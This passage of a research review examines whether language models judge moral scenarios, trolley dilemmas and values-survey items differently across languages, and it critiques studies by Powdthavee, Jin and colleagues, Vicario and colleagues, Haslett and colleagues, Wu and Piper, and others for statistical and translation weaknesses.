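People who live with corrupt officials and weak courts may write more forgivingly about bribery and tax evasion. A model trained on their texts might then judge such acts more leniently in their language. Powdthavee tested this hypothesis in Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. He assigned Danish a score of 89 and Bengali a score of 23 on an index of perceived corruption, where a high score means little corruption. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 5.

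He preregistered both studies, publicly recording his hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Study 1 had 15 scenarios in which institutions had plainly failed and nine controls about private matters, such as deceiving a friend. For each scenario, he averaged the ratings in each language, then took the standard deviation of the nine language averages. A larger standard deviation means the ratings differ more between languages.

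The spread was no larger for the institutional scenarios (0.188) than for the controls (0.200). Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in individual ratings, although this share is small partly because the scenarios differ so much from one another.

Powdthavee suspected that naming a failure outright triggers a stock response learned in safety training, whatever the language. So in Study 2, he wrote an explicit and an ambiguous version of each institutional scenario. In both versions of one scenario, a police officer wrongly accuses a driver of running a red light and suggests a payment, and the driver pays. In the explicit version, the driver knows that contesting such charges is expensive and rarely works, while in the ambiguous version, some people who contest them succeed and others don't.

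| Question | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: do languages disagree more about institutional scenarios than about controls? | Preregistered | No (p = 0.594) |
| Study 1: do languages with more different institutions give more different ratings? | Preregistered | Not significant (r = 0.38, p = 0.101) |
| Study 2: do languages disagree more about ambiguous than explicit versions? | Preregistered main test | Not significant (p = 0.086) |
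| Study 2: do ratings of ambiguous versions track institutional differences? | Preregistered | Not significant (r = 0.16, p = 0.206) |
| Study 2: is that link stronger for ambiguous than explicit versions? | Preregistered | Yes (p = 0.036), without the planned correction |
| Study 2: do languages disagree more about ambiguous versions than about controls? | Secondary | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Study 2: do ratings of ambiguous versions track institutional differences without Chinese? | Exploratory | Yes (r = 0.52, p = 0.033) |

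The one significant preregistered result is fragile. Powdthavee had planned to correct for multiple tests but relied on Bayes factors instead, and the Bayes factor for this result is 1.7, which is weak evidence. The test also treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although they come from only nine languages. The result depends on a correlation of −0.28 for the explicit versions, but the correlation was +0.38 in Study 1, which also used explicit scenarios.

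The secondary result (p = 0.007) depends heavily on the nine controls, which are separate stories rather than versions of the ambiguous scenarios with a detail removed. The published effect sizes imply that the controls' average spread between languages was about 0.10 in Study 2, half that in Study 1. The ambiguous scenarios averaged 0.180, slightly less than the Study 1 controls.

Translation could also explain the results of both the main and the secondary comparison. GPT-4o translated each explicit scenario and control into every language twice, once literally and once more naturally, and the averages combine the two versions. The ambiguous scenarios had only a literal translation. If each translation adds its own random error, averaging two can reduce the spread by up to 29%. The explicit spread was 18% smaller than the ambiguous one, so averaging could account for the whole difference.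 However, the natural translations may vary more, as they did in Study 1, which would increase the explicit spread. Comparing only the literal translations would help show whether translation explains the difference.

Missing answers could have contributed too. GPT-4o and DeepSeek refused to rate some institutional scenarios in Chinese, and GPT-4o refused some in Japanese, so those averages come from a different mix of models. The idea that certain words trigger a stock response is also doubtful, at least for the traffic scenario, because the ambiguous version still includes the police officer and the payment.

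Even a sound result would not have answered our question, because the spread of ratings across languages doesn't show how the rating in each language shifts between versions. Suppose that stating the failure outright moves the average rating from 2 to 3 in Danish and from 3 to 2 in Hindi. The languages are one point apart in both versions, so the spread stays the same even though the ratings shift in opposite directions.

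The closest thing to a published difference in shifts between languages is in Thai. Models were fairly permissive in Thai when the situation was ambiguous and much stricter when the failure was explicit, a reversal that no other language showed. This observation is exploratory and has no significance test. The two versions received similar average ratings across the languages, so there may be little overall shift to compare. Powdthavee has published the data, so another researcher could calculate the shift in each language.

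Powdthavee's exploratory analysis of DeepSeek suggests that a model's answers can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to speakers' beliefs. In Study 1, DeepSeek gave the institutional scenarios an average of 2.36 in Chinese, compared with 2.84 for four Western models. In English the gap was about half as large (2.71 against 2.94). Powdthavee attributes the larger gap in Chinese to content moderation of politically sensitive topics in that language. Study 2 produced a similar pattern.

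He collected no human judgments. His measures of institutional quality describe governments, so even a strong correlation with them wouldn't show that Bengali speakers excuse bribes more readily than Danish speakers do.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people in more than 200 countries made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English about a car with failed brakes, most of them contrasting two groups by species, number, gender, age, fitness or social status, and used Google Translate to translate them into other languages. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer ("it should save..."), which made refusals less common.

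For each factor, p is the share of dilemmas in which a model spares a given side, such as the young. The human experiment reports a related figure, the probability of sparing that side minus the probability of sparing the other. When every dilemma contrasts the two sides, this is

effect = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which draws on the same human data, gives 0.49 as an example of a worldwide effect for age. This means people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a group when it was the younger of the two, so they spared the younger side about 75% of the time.

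This is a kind of contextual shift, but it compares two variations with each other rather than one with a neutral base scenario. Someone dies whatever the car does, so neither option is the rule-breaking one. An effect of age in Swahili therefore can't substitute for a Swahili CPS.

To compare a model with people, Jin and colleagues treated the six shares as coordinates and measured the distance between the two sets:

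misalignment = √[(difference for species)² + (difference for number)² + … ]

A perfect match scores 0, and the highest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o mini did worst because it chose the same side almost every time.

The score is hard to interpret. Suppose people favor one side 70% of the time on every factor. A model that answered at random would then miss by 0.2 on each of the six factors and score 0.2 × √6 = 0.49, which beats at least 16 of the 19 models. The temperature of 0 can also penalize models with consistent views by exaggerating their preferences. A model that leaned 60–40 towards the young in every dilemma would spare them every time, so its p would be 100%.

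Both problems weaken the study's most encouraging finding, that for most models misalignment did not correlate significantly with the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English, the same as in Icelandic and higher than in Hindi (0.51) or Luxembourgish (0.37). Farid and colleagues, by contrast, found that models agreed with local judgments most often in English. A model that reads Luxembourgish poorly will answer more randomly, and on this measure random answers can look humanlike. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text in a language a model has seen.

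Preferences varied between languages, with a standard deviation of 14.7 to 24.7 (apparently in percentage points) depending on the model. The researchers identified four groups of languages in Llama 3.1 70B. The model always chose humans over pets in three of them, but gave more weight to animals in the fourth, which includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. In the group with Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference between fit and unfit people. English, Finnish and Chinese fell into the same group, which doesn't suggest a division along cultural lines.

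The unusual groups may partly reflect models' weak skill in some languages, since random misreading moves any preference towards 50%. Wording also matters. When the researchers paraphrased each prompt five ways in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases. They don't compare this variation with the variation between languages, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between languages rewording alone would have produced.

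All 19 models are at least two years old, and the oldest is a version of GPT-3. Newer Moral Machine studies don't fill this gap. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) varies nine factors and includes models that reason before answering, but it compares them with a single worldwide human average. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* uses data for separate countries, but it describes a rescaled version in which the weakest national preference on each factor becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. This preserves the order of the countries but hides how far apart they are. If national effects ranged only from 0.45 to 0.50, the lowest and highest would still become 0 and 1.

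### Overall judgments and local opinion

Studies of overall judgments keep the context fixed, but they can test whether prompting a model in a language brings its answers closer to those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) ran the largest such test, reported in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, about whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes are ever justifiable. The model answered each question ten times in each of the roughly 70 languages the surveys had used, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

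The model's answers varied with the language, but this variation didn't reproduce national differences in opinion. Its answers were closest to people's in English-speaking and Western European countries. How they differed from people's answers depended on the topic.

| Topic | The model compared with people |
|---|---|
| Cheating the public: taxes, fares, benefits, bribes | Stricter in most countries, with little variation between them |
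| Private life and bioethics: divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to levels typical of WEIRD countries in every language |
| Public order: death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with more variation between countries |

Vicario and colleagues say that the model was more restrictive about private life and bioethics than people outside WEIRD countries. This conflicts with their finding that its answers clustered at WEIRD levels, because people in WEIRD countries are more accepting. It is therefore unclear whether the model was more or less restrictive than people elsewhere.

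GPT-4o mini condemned cheating in nearly every language when asked about taxes, fares, benefits and bribes. This suggests that the lean towards keeping the rule, seen in the English base scenarios, may extend well beyond English. The evidence comes from only one older model, which rated acts in the abstract instead of choosing what to do.

Some of the convergence between countries comes from the method. The model has one set of answers per language, so Spain and Mexico share the same answers, as do Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. Where a country used several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each. Kenya's profile is 86% English and 14% Swahili, so it has to resemble Britain's, regardless of Kenyans' own views. A shared language can therefore make the profiles of WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries more similar even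 if the model has no Western bias.

Chinese and American respondents provide a cleaner comparison because they answer in different languages. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions to ten models from each country. They varied the prompt's language and whether it told the model that it was Chinese, American or neither. They then scored how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled those of individual people, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

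All 20 models answered more like Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was higher by 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. Prompting in a group's own language raised similarity to that group by 0.04, and a matching persona raised it by about as much. On the MFQ-2, the language and persona effects were both under 0.02.

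A tilt towards Americans doesn't always indicate American values, though. On the MFQ-2, even the average answers of Chinese participants were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, perhaps because the Chinese participants disagreed more among themselves. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model's tilt was substantially larger. Refusals also limit the results, since five of the models never answered some of the survey questions and so dropped out of that survey's main analysis.

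Powdthavee cites Haslett and colleagues' study as a reason to treat Chinese as an exception, arguing that training shifts models' Chinese answers towards Western values. But the study compared only Chinese and American people. Training could shift Hindi or Bengali answers in the same way, and Powdthavee kept those languages in the analysis, so the study doesn't justify removing Chinese alone.

### Do models vary less than people?

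Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected new human responses instead of using existing surveys. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and wrote down the moral of the story, which produced 588 morals (14 × 14 × 3). Seven models did the same task, prompted to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

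GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote story morals that resembled individual people's more closely than two people's morals in the same language resembled each other. Readers also usually preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. But most models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening, but individual differences explain most of the variation among people. Human-written morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those in the same language were only 0.011 more similar (p = 0.054). Fourteen people will write 14 different morals even if they share a culture, whereas all of GPT-4o's morals come from one model. It would be better to test whether a model's answers differ more between two languages than between repeated runs in one language.

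The researchers discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI text, which could also have exaggerated the contrast. Adding them back did not change the direction or significance of the results.

The small human difference matters for anyone planning a replication. If people in 14 countries draw nearly the same range of lessons from a story, a model whose answers barely change with the language may be describing those people fairly well. Only human data can show whether the model's uniformity is a fault.

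### African, South Asian and Arabic-speaking populations

Regional studies have so far focused more on bias and cultural appropriateness than on moral dilemmas. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) introduces AraBehave, a set of 1,623 culturally sensitive Arabic prompts. Native speakers from five Arab regions rated six models' answers and had to explain each rating in writing. The 29,214 ratings come to three per answer, too few for raters from all five regions to have judged the same one. The ratings show which answers Arabic speakers find appropriate, which may differ from what they would do themselves. The written explanations would still be useful in a moral study because they can show whether a rater objected to the verdict or only to the tone.

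*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two commercial models in English and Swahili. A language model judged whether pairs of English and Swahili phrases meant the same thing, and a native speaker who checked its judgments agreed with 95% of them. In one disagreement, the judging model treated "they're still learning" and *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") as similar, while the native speaker found the Swahili harsher. A difference like this could easily change how a model judges a young offender, so 95% agreement may not be enough for checking whether contextual variations mean the same thing in both languages.

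The larger studies cover South Asia through Hindi and sometimes Bengali. In Powdthavee's second study, Hindi was consistently the most permissive language in the institutional scenarios, although Bengali has the lower corruption score, which doesn't fit an explanation based on institutions alone. UniMoral includes Hindi and Arabic speakers' own judgments but can't provide a CPS.

The table also includes Li and colleagues, who compared the effects of input language and reasoning language.

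| Study | Languages | Context varied? | Local people asked? | What it shows about replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powdthavee | 9 | Yes: how clearly an institution has failed | No | No clear evidence that context changes how much languages disagree; shifts by language not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | 107 | Yes: six features of the victims | Yes, in the earlier Moral Machine experiment | The weight of a detail varies by language in older models, but misreading could be the cause |
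| Lee and colleagues | 6 | Only the values of a fictional character | Only to revise the texts | Models apply stated values less accurately in some languages |
| Farid and colleagues | 6 | No | Yes, for one of four datasets | Verdicts change with language without moving closer to local judgments |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | No | No new survey | Verdicts depend on the reasoning language as well as the input language |
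| Vicario and colleagues | About 70 | No | Yes, in existing surveys | One model condemns cheating in nearly every language; its match with opinion is best in Western countries |
| Haslett and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes, in existing surveys | Chinese prompts bring answers only slightly closer to Chinese opinion |
| Wu and Piper | 14 | No | Yes, 588 new responses | Most models vary less across languages than people do, mainly because individuals differ |
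| *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* | Arabic | No | Yes, as raters of models' answers | Nothing direct; it tests appropriateness |
| *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* | 2 | No | One native speaker checked the scoring | Nothing direct; automatic scoring can miss a change of tone in Swahili |
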